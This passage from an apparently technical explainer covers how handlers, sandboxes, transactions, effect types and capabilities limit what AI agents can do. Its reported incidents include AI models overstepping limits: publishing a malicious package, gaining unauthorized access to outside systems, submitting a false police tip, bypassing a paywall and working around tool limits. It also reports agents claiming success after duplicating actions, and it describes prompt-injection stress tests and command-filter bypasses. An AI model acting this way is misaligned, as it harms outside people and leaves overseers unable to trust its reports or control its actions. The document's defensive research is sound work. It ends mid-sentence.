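| Send | passes the message to a mail server | "Sent" | an email |

Up to this point, the weights, the transcript and the model's text are the same in all four cases. Someone who studied only the model could not tell whether Dana would get an email.

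The cases may then diverge, because the results become part of the transcript. The display handler's result might lead the model to write that a draft is ready. The simulating and sending handlers return the same word, so the model receives identical transcripts and, with the same seed, continues identically. This makes simulation a useful test, as long as the simulated results match what the real service would return. It also means that the transcript doesn't show the model whether the email was actually sent.

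The display handler doesn't rule out downstream effects, since the user can copy the draft and send it. The approval handler's protection depends on how carefully the person reviews each request. Approving everything without reading it has the same effect as using the Unix handler that always answers "y".

People can also be wrong about which handler is in place. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, collect several cases:

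- In the coding tool aider, an option to show proposed changes also modified the files, and adding the dry-run option produced no patch at all.
- A Codex agent assigned a read-only code review generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the project. The project's own files were unchanged, so checking them would have shown nothing.
- A user of the agent Goose had set it to ask for approval before running sensitive tools. A second agent, to which it delegated work, started in automatic mode and ran them without asking.
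- In a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had been told it was in an offline simulation, but a configuration error left the internet reachable. The model published a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python software, and this affected outside users.

In the last case, the model was told in its instructions that its actions were simulated, but the software connected a handler that carried them out. An action's effects depend on the connected handler, regardless of what the model is told.

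Tan and colleagues propose a programming language, ETAS, that records every request, even when a dry-run handler only simulates it. Suppose a rule requires approval before any change to a project. If an agent requests a change without approval during a dry run, the files stay the same, but the record shows the violation. Developers can fix the problem before they connect the real handler.

### Swapping "display" for "execute"

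In Karnofsky's definition, a tool and an agent both calculate the best action, but the tool reports it and the agent carries it out. Critics replied that a programmer could turn any tool into an agent by replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan". The email example supports their point, because only the handler has to change. Flutter's *Mode of interaction*, a guide for app developers, makes the same distinction between "ask" mode, in which a model has no tools or can only look things up, and "agent" mode, in which its tools can act on the world. The model and the prompt can be the same in both modes.

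So "tool" and "agent" describe a whole installation, and nobody can certify a model as a tool by examining the model alone. The installation with the display handler is still safer, because a wrong email goes nowhere until a person sends it. Karnofsky relied on programmers being able to replace the last step and choose the tool version. His critics thought that the same ease of switching would lead people to choose the agent version.

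Switching back from agent to tool can lose more than the final step, because later steps may depend on the results of earlier ones. An agent looking for a bug might run a test, read the error and then decide which file to open. If the handler only displays the request to run the test, the agent has no error to read and cannot continue unless a person runs the test and reports back. A route planner can show its whole answer at once because it already has the map.

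This supports the second half of Gwern Branwen's argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He first expects markets to favor agents because they remove slow human steps. He then argues that agents will be better at finding answers because they can choose what information to gather and what to try next. He reasons that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose only to communicate, and will beat one whenever acting helps. This reasoning assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and it concerns performance rather than safety.

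He also expects human checking to lose its value as systems improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, they increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including misclicks. People may, however, have more to contribute to tasks whose goals are harder to state than winning at chess.

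The prediction has done well so far. Eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, a commenter in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* judged that Gwern's view was winning, because developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. In September 2026, Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* described agents that publish posts, charge cards, send email, open support tickets and release software. But some software still uses models as tools. Flutter's sample crossword app uses one model to read the puzzle and another to solve the clues, both in ask mode, and ordinary code keeps track of the task list.

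### Inspecting a plan before it runs

If calculating and executing are separate steps, a person or a program can check the plan before it is executed. Erik Meijer, a computer scientist known for his work on programming languages, proposes automating this check. His talk *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (AI Engineer, 2026) begins with his account of how the coding agent Claude Code erased the contents of one of his files while he was preparing his slides.

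Meijer describes the change from chatbots to agents as a change of type, from `Question → Answer` to `Question → IO Answer`. The added `IO` means that actions can happen before the answer arrives. An agent could empty a bank account and then return a polite answer, so checking the answer can't prevent the damage.

His first change is to have the model return a plan, which a separate component executes. This leaves time to check the plan before it runs. However, a plan of type `IO Answer` is hard to check because a program can run it but can't easily see its steps. He therefore has the model write the plan as data, with every step visible.

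The write-up illustrates this with a tiny language that has three kinds of step: finish with an answer, read a file and continue with its contents, or delete a file and continue. The policy is that a plan must never delete anything. One plan reads Meijer's file and reports how many characters it contains. The plan comes with a proof that it never reaches a delete step, whatever the file contains. The words "now delete everything" in the file therefore can't cause a deletion, since the plan was fixed before the file was read. The model can also write a plan that deletes a file, but it can't prove that this plan follows the policy. An interpreter carries out a plan's steps only after a checker has verified the proof.

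The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which researchers developed in the 1990s so that a computer could check a program from an untrusted source before running it. The check answers part of the display/execute objection, because a plan that fails it never runs, even when no person is reading the plan. But the proof covers only what the policy mentions, so a policy that forbids deletion doesn't stop a plan from reading a private file. The check also can't protect against an interpreter that secretly deletes files while reading them. Meijer also points out that nobody has a mathematical definition of a safe answer, so the method suits rules about actions better than judgments about text.

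Plans that depend on judgment are harder to check in advance. Suppose an assistant must find a message about a meeting and write a suitable reply. It can't write the reply until it has read the message, so the plan must include another model call. A proof about the plan would have to hold for any text that call might return. Such a proof could show that the reply goes only to the original sender, but not that the reply is sensible.

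### Retrying an action that may already have happened

A plan that passes every check can still fail halfway through, for example because a network connection drops. The harness can safely repeat a pure call, but not necessarily a request to charge a customer. If that request gets no reply, it may never have arrived, it may still be in progress, or it may have succeeded and only the reply was lost. Trying again could charge the customer twice, and giving up could leave the customer uncharged.

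Li tested how agents handle this, using six simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and releasing software. The test software introduced faults and kept a record of every action that took effect. In 25,930 runs, Li compared nine models in a minimal harness and some of them in three production harnesses. Every task in the main experiment included an instruction to do each action exactly once.

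The rate of duplicated actions depended heavily on the fault. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the request was still in progress, checking found nothing, and the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the agent saw no error, and the figure was 74%. Runs without a fault produced no duplicates. These rates come from runs with a deliberate fault, so they don't measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

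Li also proves that checking can't always work. Two situations can begin with the same timeout. In one, the request never arrived. In the other, it is delayed and will take effect later, and until it does, any check gives the same result in both. An agent that reliably finishes the task in the first situation must eventually send the request again. If the delay is long enough, it will also resend in the second situation before any check shows a difference, and the action will happen twice. Better reasoning wouldn't help, because the agent lacks the information to tell the two situations apart.

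Waiting helps if the maximum delay is short and known. When requests took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking performed the action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour did so in only 84% of runs.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the service carries out requests with that label at most once. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If $e(s)$ is the state of the world after a request, this means

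$$e(e(s)) = e(s)$$

A pure call can be repeated safely because it leaves the state unchanged, $e(s) = s$. Repeating a card charge can bill the customer twice unless the service recognizes the second request as a repeat. In an experiment with four models, offering idempotency keys for every action that needed one reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. With no other change, the agents used the keys in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it when retrying.

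The choice of harness made little difference, except when the harness automatically retried failed requests, as many software libraries do. Automatic retries treat an effectful call as if it were pure, and they cut the share of runs with exactly one of each action from 72% to 50%. Being able to check whether an action had happened could also give agents false confidence. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of actions that they could look up afterward but that had no protection against repeats. They duplicated only 13% of actions they could not look up, because they usually asked a human operator instead.

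In the main experiment, 1,279 runs contained at least one duplicate. In 90% of them, the agent reported completing the task, so a person who read only its report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

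## Confining an AI's actions in a sandbox

A handler receives one tool call at a time, but a single call can start a program that makes thousands of requests. If the handler allows an agent to run a script, the script can open files, delete them or contact a server without another tool call. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent investigating a fault runs a routine-looking helper command. The command adds data to the computer's settings for remote logins, although the tool call doesn't mention them.

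To control what such programs do, engineers run them in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks and processes the code in it can reach.

### What happens when code opens a file

An ordinary program can't read a disk or use a network card directly. It has to ask the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware, by making a system call. When a program in a sandbox tries to open a file, the steps are roughly these:

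1. The program makes a system call that gives the file's path and the kind of access it wants, such as reading or writing.
2. The kernel works out which file the path leads to.
3. The kernel checks that file against the sandbox's rules, for example "read the system libraries, write only in the work folder".
4. If the rules allow the request, the kernel returns a handle that the program can use to read or write the file. Otherwise it returns an error, and the file stays as it was.

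Network connections go through the kernel too. Engineers who want to allow only certain websites often block every connection except one to a proxy, a separate program that forwards traffic only to approved hosts.

Chen and colleagues' research system, Cordon, includes a sandbox of this kind. Before a command runs, Cordon copies the user's working folder to a temporary one. The command can read the system files it needs, but it can write only to the copy, and by default it has no network access. If a tool declares that it needs the network, Cordon starts a proxy with a list of allowed hosts. After the command finishes, Cordon lists the files the command created, changed or deleted, whereas a simpler sandbox would just delete the copy.

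According to Zhou and colleagues, coding agents such as Claude Code typically combine an operating-system sandbox with a second layer that compares commands with text patterns or asks the user for permission. The sandbox is more dependable because it checks what a command tries to do, while pattern matching checks only the command's text. But the sandbox's rules are coarse. They confine a program to a fixed set of folders, whereas limits built into a programming language's types can narrow access for each subtask.

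### Processes, containers and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. A restricted process is an ordinary program with extra rules. A container gives a group of programs their own file tree, list of processes and network settings, but the programs still use the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor connects its simulated disk and network card to the real ones.

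| | Restricted process | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the code can see | the host's, except where the rules forbid it | its own file tree, plus any folders that the operator shares | those on its simulated disk, plus any folders that the operator shares |
| Kernel that answers its system calls | the host's | the host's | its own |
| Software whose flaws could expose the host | the host's kernel | the host's kernel and the container software | the hypervisor and the simulated devices |
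| Typical time to start | milliseconds | under a second | a fraction of a second to a minute |

The kernel is a very large program, and a serious flaw in it can let code bypass the sandbox's rules. Code in a virtual machine can crash or take over the machine's own kernel without affecting the host, unless the hypervisor also has a flaw. Operators therefore tend to choose virtual machines for code they don't trust, even though virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly.

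Stronger isolation doesn't help with access that the operator has granted. If all three sandboxes have permission to connect to a mail server, a program in any of them can send the same email.

### A sealed run as a pure function

Let $b$ be the contents of the sandbox and $s$ the state of everything outside it. If the sandbox has no connections, running code in it with arguments $a$ gives

$$R(a, b, s) = (v, b', s)$$

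The contents of the sandbox may change completely, while the outside state stays the same. Now suppose the harness starts every run from the same saved contents $b_0$ and throws $b'$ away afterward. All that remains of the run is

$$f(a, s) = (v, s)$$

Code in the sandbox might create ten thousand files and delete the whole simulated disk, but an outside observer sees only the value it returns. If the code also can't read a clock or a source of random numbers, that value depends only on the arguments, and the run is pure for that observer. The returned value can still do harm when a person or program acts on it.

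Developers use this reset for training as well as protection. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes how developers can save one prepared environment and restore it for each attempt in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Each attempt then starts from the same $b_0$, whatever the model did to the sandbox earlier.

The equations hold only if nothing crosses the boundary during the run, and an agent usually needs a connection to do useful work.

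### Connections left open

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, challenged Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did in such tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organizations. The model was running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

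In other cases, the connection was unintentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. As with the malicious PyPI package, a configuration mistake had connected a supposedly offline simulation to the internet.

Anthropic needed several searches to find these cases. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. That scan missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious. A record of connections kept at the edge of each sandbox, like the one Cordon's proxy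 produces, would have made the search much easier.

These failures didn't require a model to defeat a correctly configured sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal evaluations, which found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software to reach outside resources. Models did use various configuration mistakes, but this didn't compromise any outside systems. For people who run such tests, checking which connections are open may matter more than choosing between a container and a virtual machine.

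### Reading can be an effect

An operator might try to limit the risk by letting an agent read web pages but not submit anything. The web's rules make a similar distinction. Each request to a website names a method. GET asks for a page, while POST usually submits something, such as a form. *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force standard that defines these methods, calls a method "safe" if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET is safe in this sense and POST is not.

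The definition covers only what the client requests. Under the standard, a server may do more, such as log each request or charge an advertiser when someone follows an ad, and the client isn't accountable for effects it didn't request. The standard also prohibits site owners from letting a GET request perform an unsafe action such as a deletion, because search engines and other automated programs follow links regardless of what they do. An agent that only follows links could still delete a record on a badly designed site that breaks this rule.

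A GET-only rule can also block harmless requests. Some searches are too long to fit in a web address, so programs send them by POST even though they change nothing. The IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) proposes a separate method, QUERY, for these searches. A QUERY request carries content as POST does, but it is defined as safe and idempotent, so software can cache the answer and retry the request automatically.

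Even a web request that changes no record on the server reveals the requested URL to it. An agent that fetches `weather.example/forecast?city=Leeds` tells the site that someone is interested in Leeds. The documentation for Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* notes that publishers may keep such details from the URLs Claude fetches. It also warns against using the tool where a model handles sensitive data alongside untrusted text. That text could contain a prompt injection, which the model might follow as instructions to put the data into a URL. In the notation above, a web request changes $s$ as soon as it arrives, because another computer then holds new information.

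### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken actions on live websites that nobody had asked for. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind an access restriction or a fee, and got around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

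In the best-known case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model submitted a tip to the police saying that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms.

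The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. They called the delay of more than two months unacceptable.

The instructions listed forbidden actions, so an action nobody had thought to list could go ahead. A sandbox can reverse this by blocking every type of request its operator hasn't allowed. A rule that allowed only GET requests would probably have stopped the false tip, since forms of this kind normally use POST.

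A sandbox might not stop a model from reading data without permission. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, describes a case in which Claude obtained total vote counts that the provider normally sells. Claude didn't access or change any voter registration records. A check for altered records would have found nothing wrong, because the complaint was about unauthorised reading.

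Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). It was also modifying its training to make such behavior less likely, Fortune reports. Most of the cases involved what the company calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Separately, Anthropic had deployed a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

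Disconnecting the evaluations from the internet is the most dependable of these measures because it works however the model behaves. However, evaluators can't fully test how a model handles live websites without giving it access to some.

### Runs that share resources

Two runs can affect each other even if neither can reach the internet. Suppose two agents work in separate containers that share a folder of downloaded software to save time. If the first agent changes a file there, the second may load the changed version. The folder is part of the outside state $s$ of both runs, so a change that seems local to the first run becomes an input to the second. A shared login or database creates the same link, and so does a shared disk, since one run can fill it and make the other fail.

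Evaluators who treat runs as independent can miss what the agents do together. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Giving each run its own copy of a resource removes the link between runs. Making the resource read-only takes less space and also works for most purposes, because a run can't leave anything in it for the next one.

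### Holding effects until someone has checked them

A user who asks an agent to fix a program wants to keep the fix, so the sandbox can't discard every change. Databases have long handled a similar problem with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. Cordon applies the idea to an agent's whole task.

In the main example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarizes them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to the team. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the message might reveal the key. Cordon handles the task in this order:

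1. It keeps changes to files in a separate version of the workspace, which the agent can read but which doesn't affect the real files.
2. It puts the message in an outbox instead of sending it.
3. It records that the summary came from the logs and the message from the summary.
4. At the end, it checks the files, the outbox and this history together, and asks a person for approval where the policy requires it.
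5. If the check succeeds, it copies the changes to the real workspace and releases the message. If not, it discards both.

Because of the recorded history, Cordon can stop the message even if the summary no longer contains the exact key. It can also prevent damage that an ordinary sandbox permits. In one test, a cleanup command tried to delete many files inside its allowed folder, and Cordon discarded the pending deletions because they exceeded a limit.

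Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky tasks, and an agent without protection carried out the forbidden action in all of them. Methods modeled on existing defenses stopped 14 before the action took effect, detected 5 afterward and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it handles risks that nobody anticipated. Cordon didn't noticeably reduce success on two standard sets of harmless tasks. When the testers approved every risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, including the wait for approval. When they rejected risky actions, the average was 23.6 seconds because many tasks ended early.

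Holding messages in the outbox until the end of the task also blocks any task that depends on a reply. If the agent asks a colleague a question and needs the answer to continue, the operator has to release the question early or let the task stop there.

### Undoing an action

Cordon can discard file changes quickly. In 15 trials with deliberately failed tasks, it rolled back in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the work could resume correctly every time. Git, the tool programmers normally use to restore earlier versions of code, did worse. Its restore command left a median of 73 differences because it ignores untracked files. A more thorough Git cleanup removed those files but didn't restore changed file permissions, and 3 of the 15 trials still failed.

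A complete rollback has to restore files and the memory of running programs together. Suppose an agent changes a setting from 10 to 100 and a server loads the new value into memory. If the harness then restores only the file, the server continues to use 100. *DeltaBox* points out that many agent systems have this weakness because they undo file edits but leave running programs as they are.

Changes to outside services are even harder to undo, because the harness doesn't control those services' state. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that rents a computer from a cloud provider and then fails a later check. Restoring the local files doesn't end the rental, so the harness must send the provider another request, called a compensating action, to shut the computer down.

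If $e(s)$ is again the state after an action, a true undo is an operation $u$ with

$$u(e(s)) = s$$

Restoring a complete saved copy of a sandbox meets this condition for everything inside it, but a compensating action usually doesn't. After the rented computer is shut down, the provider may still charge for the minutes it ran, and the rental will remain in the provider's logs. Li applies the same standard to payments, counting a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged.

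A sent message can't be rolled back because the sender doesn't control the recipient's copy. If an agent emails Dana that the meeting is now at 3 pm, the harness can restore the agent's files and delete the email from the sent folder, but a copy remains on Dana's mail server. She may already have read it and canceled another appointment. The agent can send a correction, but the first message stays in place. Some mail services offer an "undo send" button, which typically works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it, much like Cordon's outbox.

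## Types and permissions that limit an AI's actions

A sandbox blocks a forbidden action when code attempts it, but by then the same code may already have sent an email that can't be unsent. If an agent writes its requests as a program, the harness can have a compiler check the program for forbidden actions before it runs. The compiler must be able to determine what each piece of code could do, and the program needs a way to hold limited permissions.

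### Types that include effects

A type normally describes data. A function of type `int → int` takes a whole number and returns one, but a programmer can't tell from this type whether the function also prints something, deletes a file or runs forever. An effect system is an extension of a type system that records which side effects a piece of code may have and checks them before the code runs. Its basic statement, known as a typing judgment, looks like this:

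$$\Gamma \vdash e : \tau \mid \varepsilon$$

The judgment means "expression $e$ has type $\tau$ and may have effects $\varepsilon$". $\Gamma$ is what the compiler already knows about the variables in $e$. Some effect systems give values a shorter judgment. *Rows and Capabilities as Modal Effects* (2025) describes one in which a value has only a type, while a computation has a type and effects.

*Koka* (Leijen, 2014) presented a programming language whose compiler works out each function's effects itself. A function that squares a number gets the type `int → total int`, where `total` means it has no effects. If a programmer adds a line that prints the number, the type becomes `int → io int`, where `io` stands for input and output. The compiler could therefore distinguish `plus` from `showplus`, although both return the same sums.

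Koka also has separate labels for random results, errors and code that may never finish. Leijen proved that code without the error label never stops with an unhandled error, and that code without the non-termination label always finishes.

### Deriving the effects of a small program

The compiler works out a program's effects from the effects of its parts. Suppose an agent writes this function, which reads a file of notes and emails the first line to a colleague:

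```
function notify(path) {
  val text = readFile(path)
  val line = firstLine(text)
  sendEmail("dana@example.com", line)
}
```

It calls three functions whose types the compiler already knows. The braces contain the effects of calling each one, and `()` means that the function returns no useful value:

```
readFile  : string → {read} string
firstLine : string → {} string
sendEmail : (string, string) → {send} ()
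```

The main rule concerns function calls. In a simplified form, it is

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash e_1 : \tau_1 \xrightarrow{\ \varepsilon\ } \tau_2 \mid \varepsilon_1 \qquad \Gamma \vdash e_2 : \tau_1 \mid \varepsilon_2}{\Gamma \vdash e_1(e_2) : \tau_2 \mid \varepsilon_1 \cup \varepsilon_2 \cup \varepsilon}$$

If both judgments above the line hold, so does the one below it. A call can have the effects of working out which function to call ($\varepsilon_1$), of working out its argument ($\varepsilon_2$) and of running the function ($\varepsilon$). For `notify`, the compiler reasons as follows:

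1. Looking up `path` has no effects and calling `readFile` may read, so `readFile(path)` has the effects `{read}`.
2. `firstLine(text)` has no effects.
3. The call to `sendEmail` has the effects `{send}`.
4. Running the three lines in order combines their effects: `{read} ∪ {} ∪ {send} = {read, send}`.
5. Defining `notify` doesn't run it, so the effects become part of its type: `notify : string → {read, send} ()`.

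The harness accepts a program if $\varepsilon \subseteq A$, where $\varepsilon$ is the program's set of effects and $A$ is the set of effects the harness allows. A harness that allows only reading would reject a program that calls `notify`, so the program would never open the file.

The effects listed in a function's type are an upper bound on the effects it can have when it runs. If `notify` sent the email only on Mondays, its type would still include `send`, because the compiler can't determine which day it will run. An effect system therefore rejects some programs that would have done no harm. But if the rules are sound and the types of the basic functions are correct, a program that passes can't have an effect outside the allowed set, whatever its input.

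The compiler can leave an effect out of a function's type if no other code can detect it. Leijen gives the example of a function that computes Fibonacci numbers by repeatedly updating two memory cells. Nothing outside the function can reach those cells, so Koka gives the function the type `total`. This is again purity for a particular observer, but here the compiler checks it.

A set of effects doesn't show their order. A program that reads private notes and then emails them has the effects `{read, send}`, and so does one that emails a greeting and then reads the notes. ETAS, the language that records requests even in a dry run, can also express rules about order. According to Tan and colleagues, its compiler checks such a rule before the program runs when it can, and otherwise leaves a monitor in the program to check it during the run.

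### Permission as a value

The label `read` covers every file, but an agent usually needs only some of them. Most programs identify a file by a text path, such as `/home/ana/taxes.pdf`, and the operating system checks whether the user running the program may open it. A program that Ana runs to sort her photos can therefore also read her tax return. An agent running under her account has the same access, and a prompt injection in a document could give the agent the path to the tax return.

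A capability is an unforgeable value whose possession is the permission to use a resource. Zhou and colleagues use capabilities for files in ELBA, their system for running programs that a model writes. Its function for reading a file accepts only a value of type `Path`, and a program can't make a `Path` out of text. The program receives one for a particular folder, here called `root`, and can narrow it to a file inside:

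```
readRIO (root // "input.txt")
```

A program that calls `readRIO "/etc/passwd"` fails the type check because a string is not a `Path`. A program could still try to reach outside the folder with `root // "../secrets"`, which the compiler accepts. When the program runs, the `//` operation works out where the path leads and rejects any result outside the original folder. The guarantee therefore depends on both the type check and this runtime check.

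Rules about the text of commands are easier to get around than a type requirement, because rewording a request doesn't help a program that needs a `Path`. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 bug that made Claude Code check only the first of several joined commands against its list of forbidden commands. A rule against reading a particular file can also miss a command that uses Python to read the file.

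An agent can pass a capability on to a sub-agent. For example, an agent with a `Path` for a whole project can delegate work on one folder by handing over a `Path` for only that folder. The sub-agent can narrow that `Path` further but can't widen it.

Code that receives a capability temporarily might keep it for later. *Capture Checking*, the documentation for an experimental feature of the programming language Scala, shows how a compiler can prevent this. In its example, a function opens a log file, passes it to an operation and closes it afterward. If the operation returns a function that would write to the file later, the compiler reports an error, because the returned function still holds the file.

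To detect this, Scala includes the capabilities that a function holds in the function's type:

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `A -> B` | takes an `A`, returns a `B` and holds no capabilities |
| `A ->{f} B` | may hold the capability `f`, and no others |
| `A => B` | may hold any capabilities |

If a language allows side effects only through capabilities, a function of type `A -> B` can't have side effects unless its argument is a capability. The list of capabilities in a type therefore works like a list of effects, except that it refers to particular resources, such as one file, while Koka's labels refer to kinds of effect.

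If the harness granted the original capabilities based on text the model had read, an attacker could obtain them by writing that text. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives them only from the user's authenticated request, so nothing the model writes can create or widen one. Each capability also has limits, such as a budget and an expiry time. Across eight benchmarks, the system had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defenses and tied for the lowest in 14. The tested version can restore some calls that one of its checks would have blocked, so the full formal guarantee doesn't cover it.

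### ELBA: asking for a program of a given type

ELBA runs a generated program only if it has the type the programmer asked for. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a public calculator that asks for an `Int`. A malicious user might tell the calculator to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. A compliant model would write a program that runs the delete command and returns 120.

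In Haskell, running a system command has an `IO` type, and any program that runs one must have an `IO` type too. The program's type is therefore `IO Int`, not `Int`, so ELBA rejects it. The files stay where they are, and the model gets the error message and can try again. This works even if the model doesn't detect that the request is malicious. However, standard Haskell has functions that hide effects from the type checker, so ELBA must limit the model to a subset of the language without them.

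An agent that can have no effects is of limited use, so a programmer can define a new effect type that allows a short list of operations. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that compiles bibliographies. It can search DBLP (a database of computer science papers), fetch an entry, and add an entry to a file. The last operation accepts only entries in a wrapper called `Trusted`, and only the fetch operation can produce that wrapper. The agent can sort and filter entries in any way, but it can't write one that it made up. In a test on 100 topics, none of the 925 citations it wrote had a wrong author, year or DOI (the standard identifier of a paper). An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

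A generated program can call the model again, for example after reading a search result. The call's type must fit the surrounding program, so a sub-agent can't have effects that its parent isn't allowed to have.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that contain agent calls. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs, so it doesn't assume that the model is honest or competent. It replaces each agent call with ordinary code that queries this function and runs the returned program only if it has the right type. The result is an ordinary program of the same type, so the guarantee already covers it. Generated programs can contain further agent calls, but only down to a fixed depth. The proof therefore starts with calls at depth zero, which always fail, and works upward one level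 at a time.

### A stress test with compromised agents

Zhou and colleagues measured the downsides of this protection using the Slack suite of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The suite combines each of 21 tasks in a simulated workplace chat with each of 5 injected instructions, for 105 combinations. In the standard test, all four models resisted every attack even without ELBA's policies, so the test couldn't show whether the policies helped.

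The researchers therefore simulated a model that always follows injected instructions. Whenever a sub-agent received data containing one, they deleted its real task and gave it only the data, so the attacker's text became its instructions. They ran each of the 105 combinations seven times, for 735 runs per model and setting.

| Model | Injections resisted with policies | Injections resisted without policies | Tasks completed with policies | Tasks completed without policies |
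|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT-5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

The perfect scores come from enforcing the policy, not from luck or the model. Under the policy, an agent that reads untrusted data keeps only the privileges of the data's source. An existing Haskell library checks this while the program runs, and the types ensure that the program can't bypass the library. A forbidden action therefore fails however the model tries to carry it out. The general claim rests on the proof, and the test gives some assurance that the researchers built the system correctly.

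With the policies on, the models completed between 33% and 44% fewer tasks. A rule that treats web pages as untrusted can also block an agent when the user wants it to read a page and act on what it finds. Even without an attack, the models completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with the policies on and 14 to 18 with them off.

### TACIT: using a secret without revealing it

TACIT, the system that Odersky and colleagues built in Scala, mainly protects secrets. The model that runs the agent is in the cloud and untrusted, but the user wants it to work with confidential files. TACIT returns the contents of such a file in a wrapper of type `Classified`, which the agent can't open. What the agent can do is supply a function, and TACIT applies it to the contents and wraps the result:

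```
secret.map(text => text.length)        // accepted
secret.map(text => file.write(text))   // rejected
```

The `map` operation accepts only functions of type `A -> B`, which hold no capabilities. Counting characters needs none, so the compiler accepts the first line. The function in the second line holds the capability `file`, so the compiler rejects it before the program runs. The agent can therefore calculate with a secret, but it can't write the secret to an ordinary file or send it over the network. For tasks that need judgment, such as summarizing a contract, the agent can use the trusted helper model, which returns the summary wrapped too.

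Printing a secret also counts as a leak when an agent runs the program, because the harness adds the printed text to the model's context, which here means sending it to the company that runs the model. If an agent prints a classified value, TACIT therefore sends the model the text `Classified(****)` and displays the real contents in the user's own terminal.

A program could also reveal something about a secret by failing, for example by dividing by zero only if a contract contains a certain name. The compiler can't rule out every such error, so TACIT catches errors at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which a program can keep inside the wrapper.

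Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project containing a folder of passwords and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 user tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, then added 11 prompts in which the user directly asked for secrets or posed as someone entitled to them, for a total of 131 trials per model and setting.

With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret in any trial. Without it, Sonnet revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11, mostly when the user asked for them. Sonnet completed 99.2% of its tasks with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. The researchers think Sonnet's 83.3% may be an artifact, because Sonnet often ran out of turns or time. In a separate test on four sets of AgentDojo tasks, where attackers have goals beyond obtaining secrets, TACIT blocked every injection but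 one.

They also tested whether agents work less well when they have to write typed Scala programs instead of ordinary tool calls. On two sets of simulated customer-service tasks, the share that each model solved rose slightly:

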